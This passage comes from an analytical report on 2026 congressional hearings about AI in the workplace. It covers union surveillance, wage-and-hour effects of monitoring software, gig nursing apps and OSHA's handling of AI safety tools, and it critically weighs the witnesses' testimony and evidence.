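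Michigan radio station WLEN reported in *Walberg calls AI labor concerns a “Halloween scare” during House hearing* that Walberg agreed with Kelley's description of the memo as a "Halloween scare". Kelley had also complained that the memo relied on academic research instead of case law. Abruzzo used research to describe how employers monitor staff, but she also cited dozens of board and court decisions. Kelley was right that the presumption was new, and the board doesn't appear to have ever adopted it.

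The memo had been withdrawn almost a year before that exchange. Morgan Lewis' *New NLRB Acting General Counsel's Actions and Increased White House Oversight* (2025) recounts that William Cowen became acting general counsel on 3 February 2025 and withdrew many of his predecessors' memos eleven days later. *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda*, from Kelley's law firm, Littler, lists GC 23-02 among them. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Reshaping Federal Labor Policy* points out that the withdrawal didn't itself change the law. It therefore left the rulings on camera footage and Facebook in place, but workers no longer had a prosecutor who would argue for the presumption and the duty to disclose.

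### Have employers used AI against unions?

Kelley testified that he had never encountered an employer trying to use AI to suppress organizing, and called the danger largely theoretical. DeSaulnier said some employers had done so. Omar (2026), in *Workforce Protections Ranking Member Omar Opening Remarks at 7th Hearing*, repeated DeSaulnier's claim in April without naming a case.

Kelley's experience isn't strong evidence here because he worked at the EEOC and the Labor Department, while workers take complaints about union-busting to the labor board. Documented cases also show employers using technology to watch organizers, including the two board rulings above.

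Steffens described a study of Amazon's response to organizing at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. The study found that the company had monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private. She also described SPOC, an Amazon mapping system that combines data on supposed threats to the business, such as unionization at Whole Foods and local union chapters. She presented SPOC as a new expansion into AI monitoring, but the article she linked to dates from October 2020.

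Amazon's conduct shows that the surveillance is real, but it doesn't establish DeSaulnier's more specific claim of retaliation, because Steffens didn't identify any worker whom an employer had singled out with AI and then punished.

### Walton's four safeguards

Walton said employers could respect Section 7 rights by adopting four practices. Existing law requires little of what he recommended.

| Safeguard | What Walton recommended | What the law requires |
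|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell workers what data the company collects, why, who sees it and how long the company keeps it | No general federal duty to notify workers; New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of monitoring |
| Manager training | Teach managers to recognize protected activity and call HR or a lawyer before acting on it | No federal requirement |
| Technical safeguards | Restrict searches for union-related terms and log every query | No federal requirement |
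| Anti-retaliation policy | Ban the use of monitoring data to punish organizing, and audit disciplinary decisions | Federal law bans the retaliation but doesn't require the policy or the audits |

His summary adds a fifth practice, documenting the business reasons for monitoring.

The state notice laws are narrower than Walton's first safeguard. New York's requires employers to warn staff that they may monitor calls, email and internet use, but not to explain how software scores the results. Abruzzo described two limited disclosure rules in federal law. An employer whose workers have a union must give the union information about tracking technology and bargain over its use. This doesn't help most workers, since only about 10 percent belong to a union. An employer that buys surveillance technology to gather information on workers' activities in a labor dispute must generally report the spending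 to the Labor Department.

### The April testimony on surveillance

Steffens wanted Congress to make employers disclose their monitoring software and its purpose, and to stop them from selling workers' data to brokers. She quoted a school bus driver who said that cameras installed to protect children now recorded drivers during their breaks, and that managers used the footage in personnel matters.

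She also said that nearly three-quarters of US employers track their workers with such tools and that 37 percent watch remote staff through live cameras. Those figures come from a survey by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, so the OECD study is more reliable.

Chatrane Birbal testified for the CHRO Association, whose nearly 400 member companies employ more than 10 million people in the United States. She said most of these companies track employees' movements and location for safety, using tools such as staff badges, facial recognition and vehicle monitoring (Birbal, 2026). She argued that existing law was sufficient and wanted a flexible federal framework to override inconsistent state rules.

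Her association's principles are stricter than that position might suggest. They include using data only for purposes compatible with the original reason for collecting it, unless the employee consents, and giving employees clear ways to raise concerns. The principle on data use would probably rule out what the bus driver described, but the driver couldn't enforce it because it is voluntary.

In his opening statement, Mackenzie said Congress should take AI's risks seriously and adopt safeguards "grounded in evidence", but he wanted better data before legislating. Omar complained that the hearing was the committee's seventh on AI in the current Congress and that Republicans still hadn't produced a bill to protect workers.

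Omar also said there was "no AI loophole" in the laws on wage theft, union-busting and discrimination, which is close to Kelley's argument. But unlike him, she stressed that the agencies lacked the staff and money to enforce those laws. Steffens put the labor board's backlog at more than 15,000 cases and said its agents' caseload had risen 52 percent since 2010.

### Wages and working time

Matthew Gizzo, who represents employers, thought AI would mostly help workers get the pay they're owed. Gizzo (2026), in *Written Testimony of Matthew Paul Gizzo*, argued that wage law is so complicated that well-meaning employers often break it, and that software can help with the hardest parts:

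- **Timekeeping.** A home health aide's travel between clients can count as paid time. Software can record it and flag overtime before it occurs.
- **Overtime exemptions.** An exempt white-collar employee must generally earn a salary of at least $684 a week and do certain kinds of work. Software can compare the person's actual duties with the legal test.
- **Worker classification.** It can flag a contractor who may legally be an employee.
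- **Pay rules in several states.** More than 30 states have a minimum wage above the federal $7.25. California and Maine require exempt employees to spend over half their time on exempt duties, while the federal test looks at their primary duty. Software can apply each state's rules and update them.

Federal investigators recovered more than $259 million for nearly 177,000 workers under the Fair Labor Standards Act in fiscal 2025, or about $1,460 each. Gizzo took this as a sign of how difficult compliance is, but the total doesn't separate honest mistakes from deliberate underpayment. He believes mistakes are far more common, based on his work advising clients, who may be more careful than employers that never consult a lawyer. He also praised the "astonishing accuracy" of classification tools without giving an error rate.

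Timekeeping software can also cause violations. Suppose a remote claims processor earns $20 an hour, and her employer's software stops the clock when she hasn't touched her mouse or keyboard for five minutes. She sometimes reads files or talks to customers on the phone for longer than that, so the software misses 12 minutes of work a day. In a five-day week, it records 40 hours when she worked 41.

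- The missing hour is overtime, so the employer owes her 1.5 × $20, or $30 a week.
- Over 50 weeks, that comes to $1,500 in back wages.
- A court would normally add the same amount in liquidated damages, for a total of $3,000, plus her attorney's fees.
- If the software did this to 200 employees, the employer would owe $600,000 before fees.

The employer could avoid the doubling by proving that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. It might also owe only the back wages if it reported the error through PAID, a Labor Department program for employers that audit themselves.

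Kelley said employers must pay for all hours worked, even if an AI tracker misses some. Steffens, who warned about this kind of undercounting, would agree with that result, but the federal act doesn't always require it. If the software recorded 35 hours and the processor worked 36, she would be $20 short but probably have no federal claim. Overtime begins after 40 hours, and courts generally check the minimum wage by averaging pay over the week. Her $700 for 36 hours comes to $19.44 an hour, far above the $7.25 minimum. She would have to rely on state law or her contract.

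In either case, she would first have to discover the five-minute rule. A timesheet that shows only her daily total wouldn't reveal it.

### The Labor Department's bulletin

In an April 2024 bulletin on how existing wage law applies to AI, the department's Wage and Hour Division told field staff that software measures of activity, such as keystroke counts, can't replace a proper assessment of hours worked. It also said that employers remain responsible when automated systems cause violations.

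Kelley complained that the bulletin didn't address employers' reliance on outside vendors, whose designs they don't control. That reliance doesn't affect who owes the wages. Kelley himself said an employer must pay for time its software misses, and he made no exception for software it bought. He also complained that the bulletin cited no empirical evidence of misuse. That criticism is fair, but he supported his own prediction that AI would improve compliance only with a law review article he had written.

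The bulletin's current status is unclear. Goldman said the current administration had removed guidance on AI, but didn't say whether that included this bulletin. Withdrawing it wouldn't change what the claims processor is owed, because the duty to pay comes from the statute, but it would leave employers with less practical advice. The newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026) reported that Birbal requested such advice when Walberg asked her how agencies could help.

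### Apps that set nurses' pay

The apps that Wells described at the 9 June hearing offer individual shifts to nurses and nursing assistants. Two nurses can see different pay for the same hours in the same hospital. Some apps encourage workers to bid against each other for a shift, which goes to whoever accepts the lowest rate.

Wells said this secrecy "could" enable surveillance wages, in which a company uses personal data to work out how little a particular worker will accept. Steffens had gone further in April, calling algorithmic wage discrimination "already a problem" in gig nursing. Wells's testimony supports only the more cautious claim, because bidding or a last-minute vacancy could also explain a difference in pay.

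Her evidence on contractor status is stronger. Companies such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health treat these workers as independent contractors, which leaves them without a guaranteed minimum wage, overtime, paid sick leave or unemployment insurance. A nursing assistant who works 48 hours in a week at $25 an hour receives $1,200, but would receive $1,300 as an employee entitled to overtime. Wells said lawmakers in at least 17 states had introduced bills since 2022 to treat the apps differently from ordinary staffing agencies.

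Supporters of contracting emphasize flexibility. Kelley said AI-enabled platforms let people choose shifts that suit them and often give them more independence. Wolfson (2026), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Education and Workforce*, argued that contractor status makes temporary work possible and attractive for physicians. His argument doesn't easily extend to gig nursing apps, because a physician with scarce skills can usually negotiate better than a nursing assistant bidding for a shift. Several witnesses also distinguished temporary physician placements from gig nursing, according to Citizen Portal.

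Goldman argued that apps help companies hide their control over workers by setting pay, rating performance and cutting off access while the companies deny that they are employers. Kelley replied that the legal test is based on control, whatever technology a company uses to exercise it. Goldman and Kelley may both be describing the same app accurately, since a nurse can choose her hours but have no say over her pay or whether she keeps her account.

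Federal policy has been moving toward Kelley's position. The Labor Department stopped enforcing a 2024 rule that made it harder to classify workers as contractors, then proposed rescinding it in February 2026, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

### Three bills on monitoring and pay

Democrats have proposed three bills that address these problems more directly, though none has become law:

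- The Stop Spying Bosses Act, which senators first introduced in 2023, would require employers to disclose workplace surveillance and ban some uses of it, including monitoring union activity.
- The Empowering App-Based Workers Act would make app companies explain how they set pay and use automated systems to manage workers.
- The Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the House in July 2025, would prohibit companies from using surveillance data to set individual workers' wages. It would also restrict personalized consumer prices.

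The Stop Spying Bosses Act has the strongest support in the testimony, because it would make Walton's first safeguard a legal duty and could help the claims processor find out why her hours were wrong. The evidence for the wage-fixing bill is weaker, since Wells didn't show that nursing apps use personal data to set pay. Banning that practice also wouldn't stop nurses from underbidding each other, nor would it make them employees.

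Goldman and Steffens supported a broader bill, the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would make it easier for app workers to qualify as employees under labor law. That would help them form a union, but it wouldn't entitle them to the minimum wage or overtime.

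## Does AI make workplaces safer, and what should OSHA do about it?

Some technology that employers use to monitor workers can also protect them. For example, a camera that records a driver's breaks can detect that she is falling asleep. At the 11 February hearing, the Workforce Protections subcommittee heard plausible accounts of how AI prevents injuries, but the most impressive figures came from a company that sells the technology.

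According to Safety+Health's *House subcommittee hearing explores AI and worker safety*, Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked in his opening statement how anyone can check that the tools work, how employers, employees and unions can all understand the technology's role, and what would protect workers' privacy while still letting employers collect useful data. He also told employers to be "wary of delegating ultimate responsibility for worker safety to AI" (WisPolitics' *Grothman at Workforce Protections Subcommittee* (2026)). Nimitz Tech credits the opening statement to Mackenzie, the chairman, but Grothman published parts of it as his own.

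### How the tools work

Witnesses described four main kinds of tool:

- **Cameras on site.** Software checks video for problems such as a missing hard hat or a forklift passing too close to someone. It alerts a supervisor or maps where near misses happen, so that the employer can change the layout. Hoplin (2026), who represents wholesalers, said it can often use cameras a warehouse already has.
- **Driver monitoring.** A camera in the cab detects drowsiness or following too closely. The employer then coaches each driver on the events it recorded.
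- **Wearables.** One wholesaler gave warehouse staff a device the size of a key fob that vibrates and beeps when they move in a way that could hurt their backs. Other devices look for signs of heat stress.
- **Prediction.** Sensors on a forklift or conveyor track vibration, temperature and braking. Software learns what normal operation looks like and flags changes that could mean a breakdown is coming. Martin (2026), in *Statement of Lorraine Martin*, said AI can also condense thousands of written reports to help safety staff spot risks.

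### The evidence from vendors and pilots

Johan Land is a senior vice president at Samsara, which sells cameras and sensors to companies with vehicle fleets. Land (2026), in *The Impact of Technology and AI on Workplace Safety*, gave the subcommittee these results:

| Result | Source | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 37 percent fewer crashes within six months | Combined data from Samsara's customers | Before and after; no comparison group given |
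| 96 percent less phone use while driving and 69 percent fewer harsh driving events | Combined data from Samsara's customers | No period or comparison group given |
| 60 percent fewer harsh driving events and a 50 percent increase in driver retention | DHL, a customer with thousands of equipped vehicles | No period or comparison group given |

The crash figure matters most, but it could overstate what the cameras did. Suppose a fleet usually has ten crashes every six months. After an unlucky period with 16, its owner buys cameras, and the number returns to ten. Crashes have fallen by more than 37 percent, even if the cameras had no effect. Combining data from many fleets doesn't solve this problem if companies tend to buy cameras after a bad period. A fairer test would be to install cameras at randomly chosen depots first and compare crashes there with crashes at the others.

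A 96 percent fall in phone use is much less likely to be luck. The cameras probably change how people drive, though Land's figures don't show how many injuries that prevents.

Martin, who heads the nonprofit National Safety Council, described a 2023 pilot at Service Center Metals. Cameras in its loading bays checked for missing or underinflated airbags, which cushion workers who fall from trucks. Daily compliance with the airbag rules rose from 25 percent to more than 90 percent. The company also reported no near misses or first-aid injuries in the two months after installation, but this is weak evidence of improvement without its usual numbers for comparison. The council doesn't sell the cameras, but it isn't a fully independent judge of AI tools because it partners with CompScience, a vendor whose software uses the council's safety model.

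### What wholesalers and masons wanted

Hoplin's main concern was cost. More than 80 percent of employers in wholesale distribution have fewer than 20 employees, and most of the industry hasn't adopted these tools. He wanted Congress to prevent overly restrictive or conflicting AI rules, but didn't ask OSHA for anything specific.

Buczkiewicz (2026) presented GEORGE, an AI system that his association of masonry contractors spent four years building. It checks for protective gear and calculates how to brace an unfinished wall so that it doesn't collapse. For a 30-foot wall, for example, it warns that external bracing is required. The bracing calculator may be its most useful feature, and its results are easy to check because it applies a published 2012 standard that contractors previously had to look up in tables. Buczkiewicz gave no injury figures. He asked for a partnership between industry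 and government, but he too made no specific request of OSHA.

### Remove the hazard first

Parker (2026), in *Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker*, supported AI safety tools but said that many of them try to change workers' behavior when the employer should change the work. He based this on the hierarchy of controls, which sets the order in which an employer should deal with a hazard:

1. Eliminate it.
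2. If that isn't possible, isolate workers from it or control it through engineering.
3. Rely on training, warnings and careful behavior only for the risk that remains.

His example was a device that monitors whether people on a production line lift correctly. Suppose a worker lifts 1,000 boxes a shift, 100 of them with bad posture. A device that halves her mistakes leaves 50 bad lifts. A conveyor that carries nine boxes out of ten leaves her with 100 lifts, and about ten of those would be bad even if her technique never improved. She would also be much less tired.

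Parker's criticism applies well to the key-fob wearable but not to some other tools discussed at the hearing. Buczkiewicz praised a lifting machine that makes an 80-pound block feel weightless, and Hoplin described robots that reduce lifting and walking by bringing bins to workers. Parker's argument is also weaker for driver monitoring, because a delivery company can't eliminate the hazards of the road.

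### Safety data and discipline

Parker also said employers generally shouldn't use safety data to discipline workers, because people who fear punishment stop talking openly about hazards and mistakes. Buczkiewicz agreed that the technology shouldn't be "used to punish". But a supervisor could easily discipline workers using a report that GEORGE can produce, which counts violations and includes time-stamped pictures.

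Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Land whether cab cameras could keep recording after a vehicle stopped and pick up a call to a doctor or union representative. Land said continuous recording was possible, though uncommon and costly, and depended on the customer's settings. That leaves Grothman's privacy question to each employer. Land didn't know of any customer that had used the cameras to capture private conversations. Casar said he supported AI for safety but still hadn't heard of clear limits.

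The industry witnesses all told Grothman that a person should stay involved in safety decisions, but Parker's example shows why that may not be enough. A robot crushed a manufacturing worker in Ohio against a wall because nobody had reprogrammed it after maintenance, which Parker called a case of "humans being in charge but also complacent". Safety professionals seem to share the concern. In a survey Martin cited, 65 percent named overreliance on AI as a key risk.

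### Work pace and warehouse injuries

Parker thought the greater danger came from technology that employers introduce for other reasons, especially productivity software. Workers who fear losing their jobs for spending too much time "off task" may skip water or bathroom breaks, or work at unsafe speeds. In *Workforce Protections Ranking Member Omar Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI Role*, Omar (2026) also warned of "dangerous work speed quotas".

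Neither gave injury figures, but the subcommittee had heard some on 17 November 2022, when Democrats held the majority. The transcript is in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Unsafe and Untenable* (2025). Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, cited a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found that Amazon employed 33 percent of US warehouse workers but accounted for 50 percent of the injuries. If so, Amazon's warehouse workers were injured at about twice the rate of other warehouse workers.

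That gap doesn't show that software caused the injuries. Eric Frumin, the coalition's health and safety director, offered more direct evidence. Early in the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers based on production metrics, and its injury rate fell significantly in 2020. It restored the requirements that October, and its serious injury rate rose 20 percent in 2021.

Manesh Rath, a lawyer who represents employers, objected that the pandemic had distorted injury data for both years. This seriously weakens Frumin's comparison, because much more than discipline changed in 2020. Rath also said that warehousing injuries had fallen from 9.5 per 100 full-time workers in 2003 to 5.0 in 2017. But those figures cover the whole industry and end several years before the dispute over Amazon.

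Rath and Frumin agreed that fast work isn't always dangerous. Rath said employers can offset higher speeds with better equipment and automation. In response to a similar point, Frumin said Amazon's injury rates were much higher in its warehouses with robots. If he's right, robots that reduce walking and lifting can still leave people with more dangerous work when the employer also raises the pace.

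### What happened to the Amazon cases

Regulators in Amazon's home state tested the argument about pace first. In March 2022 the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries announced a $60,000 fine in *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). Its inspectors found that 10 of the 12 processes they evaluated created a serious risk of injury, and they blamed the pace. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* reports a separate citation over delivery drivers in Sumner, in which the department said the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training". That is close to Parker's point, because workers need time to apply their training for it to protect them.

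The state lost its main case in July 2024, when a judge dismissed four citations, including the one for Kent, after a yearlong hearing. According to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024), he found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. Washington Retail, a trade group, reported in *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) that he also found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The state's appeals board upheld the dismissal that October, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). The department then planned to go to court, according to HR Grapevine (2024).

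Federal OSHA brought its own cases while Parker was in charge. It relied on the general duty clause, the part of the 1970 act that covers serious hazards for which OSHA has no specific standard. Repetitive lifting is one of them, because Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001. To win under the clause, OSHA must generally prove four things:

- The workplace had a hazard.
- The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
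- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
- The employer had a feasible way to eliminate or reduce it.

In January 2023 OSHA cited three Amazon warehouses and proposed $60,269 in penalties. Parker said the work was "designed for speed but not safety" (U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*). He had therefore already taken a side in this dispute when he later testified on work pace.

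OSHA and Amazon settled ten cases in December 2024, before any went to trial. Amazon agreed to assess ergonomic risks nationwide, try out engineering controls and pay $145,000 (*US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures*). OSHA withdrew its citations at nine of the ten warehouses (*Amazon Reaches Settlement to Resolve Federal Safety Accusations*). An Amazon spokesperson said the deal contained no claim of wrongdoing over the withdrawn citations and did not require the company to adopt new controls (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases*).

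The measures the department listed, such as conveyors and adjustable workstations, follow Parker's hierarchy fairly well, but they don't include slower work. The settlement also didn't resolve whether the pace of work was illegal. Its two-year term was due to expire in December 2026, and either side could seek to end the settlement after the first year.

The injury rates and the inspectors' findings make Parker's warning credible. But the Washington ruling is a reason not to treat it as proven, at least for the warehouses in that case.

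### What an employer knows when its software knows

Parker told the subcommittee that OSHA must determine what an employer knew before it can issue a citation, and that AI will complicate this. Suppose a warehouse camera system records 40 near misses between forklifts and people at the same corner and puts them on a dashboard that no manager opens. If a forklift then hits someone, OSHA would have to determine whether the employer knew about the hazard.

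The employer would probably struggle to claim it didn't know about the hazard. OSHA can usually establish knowledge by showing that an employer could have discovered the hazard with reasonable diligence, which seems to include checking its own safety dashboard. But the inspector would first have to learn that the records exist, obtain them, and work out how many of the 40 alerts were false alarms. The vendor may hold some of the data.

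This could also discourage employers from buying these systems or keeping the records, much as the risk of lawsuits may have discouraged employers in New York City from publishing bias audits. OSHA could make this less likely by giving employers credit for fixing the hazards their systems find, while treating ignored warnings as evidence that an employer knew about a hazard.

### Standards older than the technology

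Parker said some OSHA standards are too outdated to allow certain AI-enabled technology, but he didn't name any. Peters (2026) gave an example on 13 May in *Written Testimony of Melissa K. Peters*. The 1989 lockout/tagout standard generally requires workers to physically disconnect a machine from its power source before servicing it. Employers can't rely on control circuits instead, even though a modern light curtain can detect a person and stop a packaging line in under 20 milliseconds. OSHA acknowledged in 2019 that such devices may sometimes be at least as safe as disconnecting the power, but it hasn't changed the rule.

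Peters wanted to keep the old method as an option and allow alternatives that pass a documented risk assessment. That seems sensible, and Martin also supported modernizing the standard. But light curtains don't need AI, so the example is better evidence that the rule is old than that it blocks AI. Peters conceded that electronics can fail in ways a padlock doesn't, and Parker's robot example shows that someone also has to program them correctly.

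She also wanted OSHA, not the employer, to bear the burden of proof when they disagree about whether an alternative works. This is harder to justify, because the employer chose the equipment and knows much more about it.

Land and Peters both favored flexible rules on heat. Land said that sensors and wearables could identify each worker's risk, while current rules often rely on fixed thresholds. A sensor might well protect someone who becomes ill on a mild day. But a wearable is harder to inspect than a temperature limit, because the inspector has to evaluate its algorithm instead of reading a thermometer. OSHA could apply Peters's own approach by keeping a fixed limit as the minimum and letting employers add sensors.

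### Private programs and public inspectors

At the May hearing, Rep. Ryan Mackenzie said that regulation had struggled to keep pace with changes in work, and he praised companies whose safety programs go beyond the rules (*Opening Statement of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie*, 2026). Many of these programs use leading indicators, such as hazards found and fixed, which measure prevention instead of counting injuries afterward.

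Martin gave a good reason to look beyond injury counts. Between 2014 and 2024, the rate of recordable injuries fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per 100 workers, but the rate of preventable deaths stayed at 2.9 per 100,000. She wanted OSHA to start a national program to prevent serious injuries and deaths.

Sughrue (2026), a construction safety director, said the top performers in his trade association's program had injury rates 85 percent below the industry average, or were "686% safer". A rate can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the larger number appears to come from dividing the industry's rate by the members' rate, which gives about 6.9. Comparing the best companies in a voluntary program with the whole industry doesn't show that the program made them safer.

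Parker (2026), in *Written Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker*, supported leading indicators but cautioned that they are "predictive tools, not outcomes". The same caution applies to Samsara's figures on phone use and harsh driving.

He was more worried about OSHA's capacity. The agency had well under 700 inspectors, the fewest in its history, and the president's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting enforcement funds by 13.5 percent. It also proposed a 75 percent cut to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards. According to SHRM, Parker thought OSHA lacked the staff even to modernize lockout/tagout.

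These cuts would also undermine what the employers' side wanted. Peters proposed that OSHA review companies' risk assessments and run a pilot program for new technology, including AI that detects hazards. Both would need expert staff. Cutting NIOSH's research is also a poor way to promote safety technology, because NIOSH could test vendors' claims and help answer Grothman's first question.

Omar argued that strong standards can encourage innovation. She said OSHA's cotton dust standard had reduced brown lung disease and made the textile industry more productive. But she estimated that OSHA takes 5 to 12 years to write a rule, which is too long for software that changes every few months. She said states could act faster, since about half of them enforce workplace safety themselves and can set standards where OSHA has none. A broad federal preemption law could block those state standards. In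 2021, California limited employers' power to discipline warehouse workers over quotas. Omar urged the committee to consider Norcross's Warehouse Worker Protection Act.

In August 2026 OSHA extended its warehouse inspection program for five years and clarified when inspectors may expand an inspection, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). The program targets common warehouse hazards, not AI, but inspectors could use those visits to ask for quota settings and near-miss records, probably without waiting for a new standard.
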